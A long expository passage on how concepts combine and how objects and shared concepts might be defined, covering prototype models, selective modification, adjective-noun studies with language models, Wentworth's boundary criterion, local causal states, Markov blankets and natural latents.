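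The same rule also fails for contradictions. The category of apples that are not apples should be empty, but if something is an apple to degree 0.5, it is also a non-apple to degree 0.5, so under the rule it belongs to that category to degree 0.5.

Osherson and Smith at first relied on their own intuitions about guppies. Smith and colleagues cite several later experiments in which other people rated a particular red apple as more typical of "red apple" than of "apple".

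The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore draw a stronger conclusion in *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996). They argue that because people can form endlessly many new concepts, the content of a combined concept must follow from the content of its parts. Prototypes don't combine this way, they say, so concepts can't be prototypes. If this is right, it also counts against the view that a concept is just the center of a cluster.

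The pet fish is an awkward example for this argument, however, because most people have seen pet fish. They could have learned that guppies are typical by clustering the fish they saw in tanks, without combining the concepts "pet" and "fish". The argument needs a combination that nobody has encountered, and it is less obvious that people have a prototype for such a combination beyond what they can work out from its parts. Explaining how they can work out so much is still a problem for clustering.

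### Selective modification

Smith and colleagues replied to the pet fish problem with a rule that treats the adjective and the noun differently. The noun supplies a prototype, which is a list of attributes such as color and shape. Each attribute has several possible values, and each value has a number of votes for how strongly people associate it with the kind. The attribute also has a weight, which is larger if it helps to distinguish the kind from similar ones. An adjective changes this prototype in three steps:

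1. It selects the attribute it describes, such as color.
2. It moves all the votes for that attribute to the value it names, such as brown.
3. It increases the weight of that attribute.

To find how typical an item is, the model compares its votes with the prototype's. In the simplest version, with the sum taken over all attributes,

typicality = Σ weight × (shared votes − votes only in the prototype − votes only in the item).

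In Smith and colleagues' example, the prototype of an apple has 25 votes for red and 5 for green, and color has a weight of 1. A particular brown apple has 30 votes for brown. It shares no color votes with the prototype, so color contributes 1 × (0 − 30 − 30) = −60. Shape and texture match fairly well and together add 6.25, for a total of about −54. The prototype of "brown apple" has all 30 color votes on brown and a color weight of 2. When the same apple is compared with this prototype, color contributes 2 × 30 = 60, and the total rises to about 66.

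The brown apple is therefore a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a brown apple, much as a guppy is a poor example of a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish. A red apple's score also rises, from 21 as an apple to 66 as a red apple, but the increase is much smaller. This agrees with an earlier finding that the effect is larger when the adjective is unusual for the noun.

These votes were only an illustration. To collect real ones, the researchers had 60 students list the properties of fruits or vegetables, such as a carrot's color, and counted how many students mentioned each property. Another 30 students rated from 0 to 10 how well each item fitted concepts such as "vegetable" and "red vegetable". A tomato scored 6.4 as a vegetable and 8.5 as a red vegetable.

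For the four vegetable combinations, predicted and actual ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit". Smith and colleagues attribute this to the list used, which had hardly any white or long fruits. Two further studies used only red and round things, and the correlations for combinations averaged 0.94 and 0.81.

These are good results for predictions that start from lists of properties. But the researchers chose the increase in weight to fit the ratings, and for vegetables the best-fitting value ranged from about 3 in one study to 39 in another. The ratings support the idea that an adjective makes its attribute matter more, but they don't show how much more.

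The model's predictions also got worse as the phrases got longer. It handles words such as "very" and "slightly" by multiplying the votes. For vegetables, the correlation was 0.90 with a single adjective, 0.73 with an added adverb and 0.59 with two, as in "slightly non-red vegetable". The students' ratings were less consistent for the longest phrases, which may explain part of the decline.

### What else changes

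If "rubber" selects only the attribute of material, the model wrongly predicts that a rubber wine glass is rigid and shatters, because every other attribute stays as it was. Smith and colleagues concede that it may be too strong to assume one adjective affects one attribute. They cite an experiment in which people found small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so "wooden" seems to change size as well as material. They reply that people have seen many wooden spoons and may simply remember their size, but someone who has never seen a rubber wine glass has no such memory to use.

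The model can do better if "rubber" has its own values for stiffness and transparency. These would replace the wine glass's values for those features and leave its shape unchanged, as in the table. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar for "shriveled", which would change both the shape and the texture of an apple.

This still doesn't account for properties that neither parent concept has. In 1987, the psychologist James Hampton reported that people attribute such properties to combined concepts. For example, they may think that pet birds talk, but not that pets or birds in general do. Memory could explain this too, since many people have met a parrot.

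A rubber wine glass is a clearer example. Its thin stem might bend under the weight of the wine. Ordinary wine glasses don't bend this way, and most rubber things are thick enough to keep their shape. To predict the bending, someone has to imagine a thin, flexible rod with a weight on top.

A generative model could make this prediction if it treated material and shape as separate causes of how an object behaves. It could keep the shape of the wine glass, change the material to rubber and work out the consequences. This would also explain which parent concept supplies each feature. Features that depend on material come from rubber, those that depend on shape come from the wine glass, and whether the object can stand up depends on both. However, the learner would need to know some physics, which neither cluster's center would provide.

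Smith and colleagues accept that people use general knowledge of this kind. Someone who hears "apartment dog" has to realize that "apartment" describes where the dog lives, and may then infer that it is small and quiet. They suggest that selective modification could be a fast first stage, followed by slower reasoning. That is plausible, but in the case of the bent stem, the interesting inferences come from the slower reasoning.

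Another question is how far an adjective should move a feature. An object halfway in shape between a block and a ball, and equally typical of both, seems to be a better round block than a round ball, because it is round for a block. If "round" moved all the shape votes to the same value, the object would probably fit both phrases equally well. Smith and colleagues propose leaving some of a block's votes on square. The best example of a round block would then not be perfectly round, which they had not yet tested.

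### Stone lions and fake guns

"Stone lion" and "rubber wine glass" both combine a familiar shape with an unusual material, but a stone lion is not a lion, while a rubber wine glass is arguably still a wine glass. Selective modification describes what the statue looks like but not whether it counts as a lion. The two cases probably differ because people use different criteria for membership. The story of the altered raccoon suggested that an animal's kind depends on its origin and what is inside it, but a wine glass only has to hold wine.

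Adding "fake" to "gun" keeps the appearance but removes the function. Smith and colleagues say their model can't handle such adjectives, because "fake" changes so many properties at once. A fake apple, for example, has roughly the right color and shape but the wrong texture, taste and origin.

The effect of "fake" also depends on the noun and the situation. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) observe in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* that a fake watch is usually still a watch, but a fake dollar bill is usually not a dollar bill. Paid actors hired to fill a square might be a fake crowd and still a crowd, while a group of painted dummies has a weaker claim to be one. Even "homemade" can exclude something from the noun's category, since a homemade cat may not be a cat.

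Ross and colleagues compared language models' answers to questions of this form with people's answers, using 798 pairs. Of these, 180 never appeared in a large collection of web text, so they were probably new to both the people and the models. People still agreed with one another about many of them. When a short description of the situation made the answer clear, several of the larger models did about as well as people, and almost all the models handled new pairs as well as common ones. Without a description, no model matched the spread of human answers on more than 75% of the pairs. The models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, are now more than two years old, so current ones may do better.

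A person can judge a new word pair correctly without combining the words' meanings. Someone asked about a counterfeit scarf might conclude that it is still a scarf because a counterfeit watch is still a watch, and scarves, like watches, are accessories. Defenders of clustering should welcome this explanation because it relies only on similarity to known cases.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested analogy with a program that stored people's answers about common adjective-noun pairs. To predict the answers about another pair, the program used up to five of the most similar pairs in its memory. The researchers scored each prediction by its distance from the real spread of answers, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). On new pairs, the best version of the program averaged 0.25, while Llama 3 averaged 0.17. The program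 did especially badly on "homemade money" (0.81), because almost every homemade thing in its memory still counted as what the noun names.

Ross and colleagues also asked people to use analogies deliberately. For several pairs, their answers differed significantly from those of people given no instructions about how to reason. Ross and colleagues conclude that both people and language models probably combine meanings in such cases. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because analogy worked for many pairs, and the program knew only 279 pairs and might have found better analogies with a larger memory.

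### Putting shapes together

Experimenters can use meaningless shapes to avoid the associations people already have with words. In *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2024) showed people up to six "alien figures" with the same name. Each figure consisted of one to three simple shapes joined at their edges. Participants then decided which other figures should have that name.

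The researchers' main model treats a concept as a short computer program that generates figures, such as "join any shape to a copy of itself". It gives more weight to simple programs and to programs that could have generated few other figures. If one program can generate 4 figures and another can generate 100, then three examples that fit both are 25³, or 15,625, times as probable under the narrower program.

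This model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 with people's judgments. A model that compared whole images, using features from a neural network, reached only 0.58. Another similarity model reached 0.81 when given a description of each figure's shapes, connections and orientation. So a learner can do well using similarity if it already has the right parts. That similarity model did worse on abstract rules such as "two of the same shape", which people could extend to a shape that had not appeared in the examples. The neural network wasn't trained on these figures, so its low score doesn't show that a network couldn't learn them.

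When Zhou and colleagues asked people to make new figures after showing them doubled versions of three of the four available shapes, people tended to double the fourth, which the program model had not predicted. The participants seem to have treated the examples as an unfinished set, while the model treated each one as an independent draw.

The figures are simpler than a rubber wine glass in that their parts never conflict. A triangle stays the same triangle whatever it is attached to, so the learner never has to decide which part's properties take precedence.

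### Rubber on the right object

An image generator asked for a rubber wine glass beside a glass duck has to match each material to the right object, even though rubber ducks and glass wine glasses are far more common. Researchers call this attribute binding. T2I-CompBench++, a test that *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) uses to compare image generators, scores it separately for color, shape and texture.

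*SANEval* (2026) introduces another such test and reports that image generators still struggle to bind attributes when a picture contains several objects. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models that draw by writing code, and reports that every model was much better at binding color and shape than texture. But the drawing format those models used is poorly suited to textures, so the result may have little to do with how well they understand texture.

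Even a model that binds properties to objects correctly would have to infer the bent stem, which the request doesn't mention. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) describes R2I-Bench, a test whose prompts have commonsense or causal requirements that the model has to infer. It also notes that model rankings can change with the type of prompt, so a good score on colors would not guarantee a good rubber wine glass. Researchers also can't be sure that the combination was new to the model unless they check its training data, as Ross and colleagues tried to do with a stand-in for that data.

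### What adjectives refer to

Selective modification assumes that adjectives and nouns have different jobs. In *Interoperable High Level Structures*, a set of rough notes on language, Wentworth and Lorell suggest a reason for this difference. They propose that both kinds of word are based on natural latents, quantities that account for what several things have in common and that a learner could work out from any one of them. For a noun such as "mai tai", the things are individual cocktails, and studying one or a few closely would reveal the general properties of the rest. For an adjective, the things are parts of one object. For example, many different small patches of a car's body each reveal its color.

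"Rubber" fits this proposal well. Almost any small piece of a rubber wine glass would be recognizable as rubber, but none would be recognizable as part of a wine glass. "Fake" fits less well, since a piece of a fake gun may be ordinary steel.

The notes give no rule for combining the two kinds of word. Wentworth and Lorell are still working out what makes an apple's redness and a car's redness the same property, since each belongs to the parts of a different object. They are also unsure whether a learner should identify apples first and then their colors, or use properties such as color to decide which objects are apples.

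They expect different kinds of minds to agree less about adjectives than about nouns, because many adjectives depend on human senses. "Red" is probably a less natural concept for someone blind from birth, and perhaps for a machine without cameras. "Rubber" should be easier to share than "red", because flexibility affects how an object behaves whether or not anyone can see it.

Their account of nouns seems right to exclude the stone lion from the category of lions, because close study of the statue would reveal almost nothing that lions have in common beyond their outward shape. But it might also exclude the rubber wine glass from the category of wine glasses, because ordinary ones share the chemistry of glass and the way it breaks. People would probably still call the rubber one a wine glass, since they could drink wine from it.

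## Defining an object by its low-level structure

Wentworth's definition of an object concerns where the object is. People can agree about where a rubber wine glass is even if they disagree about whether it is really a wine glass.

### Inside, far away and in between

The definition divides the variables in the simulated garden into three groups:

- X: the variables inside a boundary, such as the positions of the flower's molecules.
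- Y: the variables far away from that boundary.
- Z: the variables in between, such as the positions of nearby air molecules.

X affects Y only through Z, and Z is noisy. Air molecules collide so often that they quickly lose any trace of where a particular cell was. But the flower's outer shape still deflects wind, raindrops and insects, and it forms an image in the eye of anyone looking at it. The summary f(X) contains the information about X that reaches Y through Z. Once an observer knows f(X), the rest of X provides no further information about Y, which is written I(X;Y | f(X)) = 0.

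The boundary extends through time as well as space, so X includes the flower at noon, at one o'clock and so on. The user draws the outline at time zero, and the code has to determine it at other times. Suppose someone moves the flower across the garden after noon but the boundary stays where it was. The flower is then inside the boundary at noon but far outside it at one o'clock. Its cells have kept nearly the same arrangement, so X contains a lot of information about Y, and f(X) has to include the arrangement. If the boundary had moved with the flower, f(X) could have left the arrangement out.

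Wentworth therefore proposes that the flower's true boundary is one that makes the information in f(X) locally minimal, meaning lower than for similar boundaries. The global minimum is useless, because a boundary enclosing the whole garden would leave nothing far away to have information about. A single petal also has a locally minimal boundary, so the user has to start with an outline of the whole flower. The outline can be rough, because the code can adjust it to the nearest minimum.

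### A worked example

Wentworth gives no numbers, so this example is our own. Suppose an object contains 100 random bits, of which five affect its surroundings and the other 95 describe its inner structure. We can score a boundary by the mutual information between X and Y, where lower is better. This mutual information is how much an observer can learn from f(X) about things far away.

A boundary that moves with the object scores 5 bits. A boundary that stays in place has the object inside it at first and outside it later. If the object's bits never change, X reveals all 100 bits of the later object, so this boundary scores 100 bits.

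Real structures do change. Suppose each of the 95 inner bits has a 0.1 probability of flipping by the time the object is outside. The uncertainty this adds to each bit is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so each inner bit still carries about 0.53 bits of information about its later value. Together they carry about 50 bits, and the boundary left behind scores about 55. (Written out in full, its summary would still have to list all 100 bits, because every inner bit remains some evidence about its later value. Mutual information is the better measure because it gives little weight to details that hardly last.)

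An object can also change almost completely and still be the same object. If each inner bit flips with probability 0.1 every day, the inner structure after ten days carries less than 1 bit of information about how it started. But a boundary that followed the object for nine days and then lost it would still score about 55, because the structure on the ninth day predicts the structure on the tenth. The boundary can therefore keep following a flower as it blooms and wilts.

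By contrast, the molecules in a cubic meter of air mix so quickly that their current arrangement is almost no help in predicting their arrangement a minute later. A boundary moved to follow the air scores little better than a fixed one, so the air does not form a lasting object.

### A world without chance

One of Wentworth's objections to his own proposal is that mutual information requires uncertainty. If the garden is deterministic and an observer knows its exact starting state, the observer can already compute everything in Y, so X adds no information and every boundary scores zero.

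Wentworth lists three possible sources of uncertainty: quantum noise, a random starting state, and an observer who doesn't know the details. He calls the observer the obvious answer but isn't fully satisfied with it, because a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He prefers an answer based on causality, in which the summary would also have to include whatever is needed to predict Y after an intervention, such as moving one of the flower's cells. Even in a deterministic world, we can ask what would have happened if that cell had been somewhere else. He suggests that chaos would then take the place of noise, but calls this "very hand-wavy".

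Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, gives a similar, precise definition of an individual in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same fixed rule, each according to the states of nearby cells. The test is to overwrite a region with different patterns, run the rule each time, and check whether a later region reveals which pattern was used. An individual's history is a series of regions that pass this test for at least three quarters of the possible patterns and whose actual contents change by only a few bits per step. As in our example, many small changes can add up to a complete change.

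Doubrovinski also proves that observing an automaton's history is not enough to determine whether two copies of a pattern are causally separate. The proof compares two automata that start with the same two copies and never change. In one, each cell keeps its state. In the other, each cell has a second layer whose contents move one cell to the right at every step, but the layer is blank, so the movement makes no difference. The two histories are identical, so no measurement of them could distinguish the automata. But anything written in the second layer of the left copy would later reach the right copy, so the copies in that automaton are not causally separate.

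This supports Wentworth's view that a deterministic world needs interventions. It also helps tell apart two daisies with identical contents, because bending one leaves the other straight.

### Microwaves and scanners

Another objection is that microwaves passing through the flower could carry information about its cells to the other side of the garden. Wentworth replies that the boundaries separate variables and don't have to be physical surfaces, so we can count the microwaves as nearby. When they hit something else, noise will usually wipe out the details they carry. He also wants to describe a whole world of objects, so the far-away variables that matter are those inside other objects.

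The reply makes an exception for instruments designed to detect such signals, but these instruments can weaken the criterion. Suppose a scanner copies 60 of the 95 inner bits in our example to a distant computer. The moving boundary now scores 65 bits and the one left behind scores about 84, so the moving boundary is still better. But if the scanner copies all 95 inner bits perfectly, both boundaries score 100, and the criterion gives no reason to follow the object. We could restore the difference by counting the computer as nearby, but then the result would depend partly on a person's decision about what counts as nearby.

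Mass-produced objects raise a similar problem. We can learn a printed book's text from other copies, so the text belongs in the summary whichever boundary we choose. Only details specific to one copy, such as its creases, give us a reason to choose the boundary around that copy.

### Contrived boundaries

A contrived boundary could also score well. If it enclosed every particle that had interacted with the flower, almost no information would get out. To prevent this, Wentworth adds the boundary's complexity to its score. In our example, the contrived boundary could save at most 5 bits compared with the one that moves with the object, but specifying which 1,000 of a million air molecules it includes would take about 11,400 bits, so its score would be much worse.

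Doubrovinski applies a similar penalty, based on the length of a program that locates the region. This rules out regions assembled cell by cell from wherever the information is, but not odd regions that are easy to describe. In one automaton, any starting pattern eventually produces four exact copies of itself that move apart. The right half of one copy and the left half of another together contain all the information in the original, take up no more space and are just as easy to locate. Doubrovinski excludes this combination by also requiring an individual to be connected. Wentworth's definition has no such requirement.

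Penalizing complexity could also favor shapes that are too simple. A sphere is easier to describe than the outline of a flower, and a sphere that moved with the flower would hide its cells just as well. The method would choose the flower's real outline only if the extra air in the sphere added enough information to the summary, and Wentworth did not estimate how much it would add. This matters because the code in the original task has to list the particles inside the flower and leave out the air around it.

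### Following a flower without knowing its cells

People have kept track of flowers for thousands of years without knowing anything about cells. Wentworth answers, as he did about the veins of the flower outside his apartment, that people only need to expect some inner structure to last.

He also argues that this ignorance is one reason to expect human concepts to fit his definition. The summary f(X) contains exactly what an observer can learn about a flower from far away. If people form their concepts of flowers from that information, those concepts should resemble f(X).

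This explains why people would know what the summary contains, but it doesn't show that they use the criterion to find the boundary. The infants in Kellman and Spelke's experiments treated the two ends of a rod as one object because the ends moved together. Grouping by movement would usually give the same boundary as the criterion, because an object's surface normally moves with its insides, but it requires no beliefs about hidden structure. The two methods could give different results for something like a flock of birds, which people can follow by its movement even if individual birds come and go.

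### The wave test

When Wentworth published the definition, he had an argument but no working code, and simulating a flower molecule by molecule would have taken too much computation. He suggested testing the idea on a wave instead. A wave is made up of different particles as it travels, its shape can change, and similar waves may be nearby. A program would have to start with an outline of one wave and find the boundary that follows that wave.

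Wentworth does not appear to have published results from this test. His later slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, use billiards and electronics as physical examples. One slide lists five values that measure how strongly variables vary together. The first is about 598,000, the second is 121 and the others are below 1, so a single number could capture nearly all of the shared variation. This result supports the claim that a small summary can be enough once someone has chosen the boundaries, but it doesn't test whether the criterion can find them.

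A wave may also be a harder test than it looks, because the criterion works best when an object has a lot of hidden structure, like the 95 inner bits in our example. A smooth wave has little structure beyond its height and shape, which also affect things far away. A boundary that stopped following the wave might therefore score only slightly worse than one that kept following it.

Other researchers have written programs that find objects in low-level data. None of these programs minimizes f(X), so their results don't directly test Wentworth's criterion, but they show how much a program can find without labels.

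### Local causal states

Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, look for objects by asking what each point in space and time predicts. They mainly use cellular automata made of a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Influence can therefore spread by only one cell per step. The method labels each cell at each time in three steps:

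1. Record the cell's value and all the earlier values that could have influenced it, usually going back only a few steps.
2. Estimate the probability of each possible pattern among the later values that the cell could influence.
3. Give two points the same label if their pasts lead to the same probabilities.

These labels are the local causal states. Each is the smallest summary of a point's past that keeps all the information relevant to its future, so it is much like f(X), with the past as X and the future as Y.

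To find objects, the method first looks for a background in which the labels repeat regularly. An object is a small region with other labels that is surrounded by background and persists from one step to the next. It can move, but no faster than influence can spread.

In the rule 54 automaton, the background alternates between two patterns. A row that repeats 0001 becomes a row that repeats 1110. One step later the row repeats 0001 again, but shifted by two cells, and the original row returns after four steps. The method used eight labels for this background, four for each pattern. When Rupe and Crutchfield started the automaton from a random row, the regions without these labels corresponded closely to the moving "particles" that an earlier analysis had identified using the rule itself. The new method used only the history of the cells and how fast influence spreads, not the rule.

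The labels can also reveal a background that people can't easily see. In rule 22, the background looks irregular, but its labels repeat every four cells and every four steps.

Both automata are deterministic and the uncertainty comes from their random starting rows, so at least one of Wentworth's answers to the problem of determinism works in practice. The method also fits his reply to Byrnes, because it is a form of clustering in which the only feature is what happens next. But its objects are patterns that stand out from a regular background, and a garden has no background as regular as a row of repeating 0001s.

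Researchers have since tried the method on fluids and weather. *Towards Unsupervised Segmentation of Extreme Weather Events* (2019) reports that, in simulated two-dimensional turbulence, the method found vortices that two specialist methods had both identified, others that only one of them had identified, and some new structures.

*DisCo* (2019) applied the method to a harder case, water vapor in a climate simulation. Cyclones left visible traces, but the labels did not single them out. The paper compares this to describing a hurricane as just a local concentration of water vapor. A hurricane also rotates, and the method used only three time steps, too few to capture much of the rotation. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reports that with data on how water vapor moves, some labels did correspond to hurricanes, in agreement with the rules of thumb that climate scientists use.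 The method can therefore find a familiar object without labeled examples, but its success depends on what people choose to measure.

### Dynamic Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an object from its environment. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, b, learning the state of the environment, s, tells them nothing more about the object's interior, z:

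p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

This is similar to the role of Z in Wentworth's definition, except that the blanket is the object's own boundary. But in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) point out that a blanket is not enough to make something an object, because every arbitrary piece of a system has one. They therefore look for the division into objects that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

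Their algorithm labels each observed element, such as a particle or a point on a fuse, as environment, boundary or interior. It also infers a few numbers that summarize each group's state, assuming that the interior and the environment affect each other only through the boundary. The algorithm then alternates between improving the labels and the summaries, much like the expectation–maximization loop that sorted petals. An element's label can change over time, so an object can move or replace its material.

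Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulated systems. The simplest was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a swinging ball at one end sends the ball at the other end swinging. An older method with fixed labels always identified the middle ball as the object. The new algorithm most often identified whichever balls were swinging, on either side. Its second most common result treated the still balls as a boundary between the two sides. Both results match ways people see the cradle.

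The other results are harder to interpret. One system was the Lorenz attractor, a single point that moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labeled the point as the object when it was on one loop and as the environment when it was on the other. Few people would call the point two things, though Beck and Ramstead suggest it could be one object changing its identity.

They also simulated particles that gather into something like a cell. They allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five, including a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a compact nucleus. The complex membrane was the simple one after it grew structures resembling flagella, so the algorithm had counted different stages of the same parts as separate objects. That is useful for classifying the stages but would be a mistake in Wentworth's task, where a flower has to count as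 the same flower after it blooms.

The test closest to Wentworth's wave was a flame moving along a fuse. The researchers simulated 200 flames, and the algorithm received the temperature and the amounts of fuel and oxidizer at 200 points along the fuse. It usually labeled the burning region as the object and the region's front and back as its boundary. When a flame went out, the object disappeared. In some runs, the algorithm instead labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these solutions scored worse on its own measure.

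The algorithm therefore followed an object whose material was constantly changing, which a list of molecules or a fixed region of space could not do. It was not given an outline of the object, but people had chosen what to measure and how many objects to look for. Beck and Ramstead also wanted the results to largely match human intuition, and they judged whether the labels were sensible. This leaves some room for Byrnes's suspicion that a method's designer may build intuition into it. They add that the algorithm does not predict reliably, partly because it treats the dynamics as linear. Each fuse had only one flame, so the experiment did not test whether the algorithm could tell two similar flames apart, as Wentworth's code would have to do with two similar flowers.

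## When two learners must share a concept

The algorithms in the last section found objects in raw data without labels, but each worked alone. A second learner might have found different objects in the same data. Language is some evidence that people mostly find the same objects.

### Words need concepts to attach to

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), gives a more extreme version of their argument that babies find candidate meanings before they hear the words. Suppose a child sees the world as black-and-white pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Each picture contains a million bits, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a word could in principle refer to any set of them.

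If the child thought every set equally likely, she could infer nothing about one picture from the label on another. She would have to see every possible picture with its label before she knew the word. That is about 10^301,030 pictures, while the known universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Real children need only a handful of examples, sometimes just one. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the meanings a child can attach to a word must be a tiny fraction of all possible meanings.

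A commenter replied that the set of possible meanings could be immense, as long as children and adults expect the same ones. In the commenter's example, Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and Bob can send her only a few words. If he says "the moon", she knows which moon he means because they both come from Earth. Wentworth agreed, and said the claim should be that few meanings have a significant prior probability, the probability a learner gives them before seeing any examples.

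Most of the argument still holds after this correction. The number of examples a child needs depends on the prior probability of the right meaning, not on the number of improbable alternatives. But the child and the adult still have to favor the same few meanings, and having similar brains would be enough to make them do so. So fast word learning is not, by itself, a reason to expect a machine to share our concepts.

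### Two stages

Byrnes, commenting on the same post, separated learning a concept from learning its name. The brain first builds a generative model with latent variables from sensory data, then attaches words to those variables. A child who sees several teddy bears forms a latent variable for them before she knows what they are called. When someone points to one and says "teddy bear", that variable is already active, and the name attaches to it.

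Wentworth agrees that there are two stages, but he and Byrnes disagree about how much anyone can say about the first. Byrnes thinks people share latent variables because they have almost the same learning algorithm and live in similar surroundings. He doubts that we can describe those variables except as whatever the human algorithm produces. Wentworth wants a description that doesn't depend on the algorithm, and he uses language as evidence for it. Since people understand one another, researchers can ask what kinds of latent variable two different minds could both have, and work backward from there.

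### Mediation and redundancy

The kind of variable that Wentworth and Lorell propose is a natural latent. Suppose a learner's data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as what it observes in two different places. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once the learner knows Λ, the two parts are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: the learner can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

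Wentworth's earlier account of independence did not require redundancy. In the garden with two kinds of flower, this requirement rules out a flower's exact petal length, which nobody can work out from the stem. The kind of flower comes much closer to meeting it. We calculate that seeing only the petal reduces the average uncertainty about the kind from 1 bit to 0.24 bits, and seeing only the stem reduces it by the same amount.

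Redundancy without mediation isn't enough either. A car's color can be learned from any patch of its body, but two neighboring patches may also share a shadow, which the color does not explain.

Both conditions usually hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. For two parts, the mediation error is the mutual information that remains between them once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part.

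Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The parts are two small chunks of the gas that are not too close together. A cubic millimeter of air contains about 25 million billion molecules, and their speeds determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Either chunk alone is therefore enough to work out the temperature. Collisions scramble everything else so thoroughly that, once we know the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the other.

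Even temperature fits only approximately. It varies continuously, so we have to round it before we can count its bits. Mediation fails if we round so coarsely that the two chunks share digits missing from the rounded value, and redundancy fails if we round so finely that we can't determine the last digit from a single chunk. We estimate that a good compromise leaves errors of around one bit, compared with the 20 or so bits needed to state the temperature that precisely within a range of 30 degrees.

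### Mediators determine redundant variables

The first of Wentworth and Lorell's two main theorems is that if Λ mediates between the parts and another variable Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

With two parts and no errors, the proof is short. Once we know Λ, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent. But computing Λ′ from X₁ always gives the same value as computing it from X₂. Two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies, so once we know Λ, Λ′ can have only one value.

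With errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who flips a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The two batches usually have the same winner, but not always, and after seeing one batch Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the other. Almost all of this comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits.

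A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other.

### Alice and Bob

The second theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who may have built their models in completely different ways. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the data, divide it into the same two parts, and each have a latent variable that mediates between the parts. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

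The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses the whole of X₁ as his latent variable. This trivially mediates, because once he knows X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well have used X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

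Alice might think about the gas's temperature while Bob keeps a record of every molecule in the left chunk. Anyone with Bob's record could compute the temperature. If Alice's variable also included the position of one molecule on the right, it would still mediate, but Bob's record would not contain that position.

The theorem also helps with the earlier puzzle in which Alice thinks in terms of a biased die and Bob uses a neural network. Here the parts are two long runs of rolls. If Bob predicts the second run directly from the first, the first run is in effect his latent variable, and Alice can estimate the die's bias from it. Bob's network need not compute the bias, because "sharing" a concept here only means that one learner's variable contains the information in the other's.

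Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons why a learner might use natural latents. A learner that can pass only limited information between parts of its model should favor the smallest variable that mediates. A learner that can't rely on any single input should track whatever is redundant across its inputs. Both reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell haven't proved that either constraint leads a learner to use natural latents.

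### When there is no natural latent

Some data have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the data always agree about some quantity and are independent once we know it.

The drawer with two hidden coins shows how this can fail. If each part is a single toss, the coin's identity explains everything the parts share, but one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. The only quantity that can be determined with certainty from either toss alone is a constant, which explains none of what the tosses share. If each part is a run of ten tosses, the uncertainty left by one part (the redundancy error) falls to about 0.003 bits, so any mediator Bob uses must leave no more than about 0.006 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

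With the same pair of coins, Alice therefore has no guarantee from single tosses but a very good one from runs of ten. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. Whether a concept counts as natural can depend on how much data each part contains.

### Two runs on the iris data

Wentworth and Lorell tried out the theory on clusters in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, which assumes, as a first approximation, that words refer to clusters. They used the iris dataset, a standard collection of four measurements from each of about 150 flowers: the length and width of the petals and of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath them. They fitted a mixture model to the data twice, from different starting points, and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob.

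The latent variable is the cluster label, and the parts are the four features. The mediation error was zero in both runs because this type of model assumes that features are independent within each cluster. That assumption is false for the real flowers, since longer sepals tend to be wider even within a species. For redundancy, they measured how much information about the label is lost when the learner ignores one feature. This redundancy condition is easier to satisfy than the one in their later theorems, which requires any one part to be enough to determine the latent variable.

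| Feature ignored | Bits lost, first run | Bits lost, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

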